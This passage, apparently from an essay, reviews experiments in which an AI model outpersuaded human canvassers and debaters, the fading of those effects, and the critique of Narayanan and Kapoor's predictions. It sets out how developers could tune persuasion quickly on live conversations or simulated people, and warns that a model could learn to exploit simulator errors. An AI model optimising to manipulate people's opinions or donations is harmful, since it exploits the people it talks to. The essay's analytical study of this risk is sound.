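The fourth experiment measured what people did as well as what they said. Participants talked to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

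The canvassers had to work by text with strangers who had been paid to take part, and much of their skill may depend on being heard or seen. It's also easier to give away a £1 bonus than to set up a monthly payment. Still, a model not built for fundraising clearly beat professionals at raising money for a cause they knew well.

Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants got a new chance to donate about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect.

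### Where the skill came from

The researchers in these experiments gave general-purpose models a few instructions on how to persuade. Most of the models' facts and arguments must have come from human writing. Real conversations contributed indirectly, because the researchers based those instructions on the strategies that had worked best in their earlier experiments on people. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which may have made the models more convincing, but we can't tell from the study by how much. The study reports no practice on simulated listeners.

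Future systems could learn directly from conversations. If individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, a developer would need about 3,200 conversations per strategy to detect a 1-point difference between two strategies. Since thousands of people can chat at the same time, the developer could have the answer within a day. Hackenburg and colleagues keep most of their transcripts private partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. But a system trained on such quick feedback would learn to produce the immediate change in opinion, most of which fades. Measuring the lasting effect would still take months.

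Simulated listeners would be faster still. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person would. They reported an accuracy of 85%, measured relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers when asked the same questions two weeks later. If a person repeats 80 of 100 answers and the model matches 68, its accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

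That is a sensible measure, since no model should have to predict people better than they predict themselves. But it mostly covers opinions people already hold, and a persuader needs to know how they will react to a new argument. The interviews are also real data that someone has to collect. Similarly, programs had to learn Diplomacy players' conventions from records of human games.

Later work found larger errors. In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with simulated versions of themselves in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and the simulation's was only about 0.2 on average, and the simulated answers varied too little. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer a political survey. Its answers were close to the public's on average but also varied too little, and small changes in the prompt could alter the results.

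A developer could use such simulations to discard obviously weak arguments. Training a persuasive AI system on the simulations for long would be riskier, because it might learn arguments that persuade a language model but not people, much as a robot trained in simulation can learn to exploit errors in the physics program.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Readers often remember the essay as making a broader prediction that AI would not surpass people at forecasting or persuasion.

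They base their predictions on the view that chance limits performance in both forecasting and persuasion, and that people are already near the limit. They concede that the predictions need to be more precise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration or limited patience.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, says the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have been falsified or soon will be. That is premature for forecasting. The equal scores on ForecastBench fit what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and a team of professionals still beat the bots in the spring. The AI win in the Metaculus Cup is stronger evidence against them, but the contest covered many subjects besides geopolitics and did not set the AI against a trained team. The forecasting prediction will have failed if AI systems now pull clearly ahead of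 such teams, but it will look very good if they stop at about the same level.

The persuasion experiments don't test the prediction directly. People lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey. The essay had already questioned experiments in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. A £1 donation is even weaker evidence that AI can talk someone into harming themselves.

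The results count against the reasoning behind the prediction. If people were already close to the limit of persuasion, an AI system could not have changed opinions roughly 50% more than elite debaters did. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that human slowness is irrelevant in most fields, yet speed explains most of the AI's lead here. They could reply that slow typing is one of the minor failings they meant to allow for, but a campaign or a swindler who uses AI still benefits from that speed.

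A proper test would require persuading people to do something bad for them, and an ethics committee is very unlikely to approve one with high stakes. Fraud investigations may provide better evidence, if investigators record whether the victim was talking to a person or a machine.
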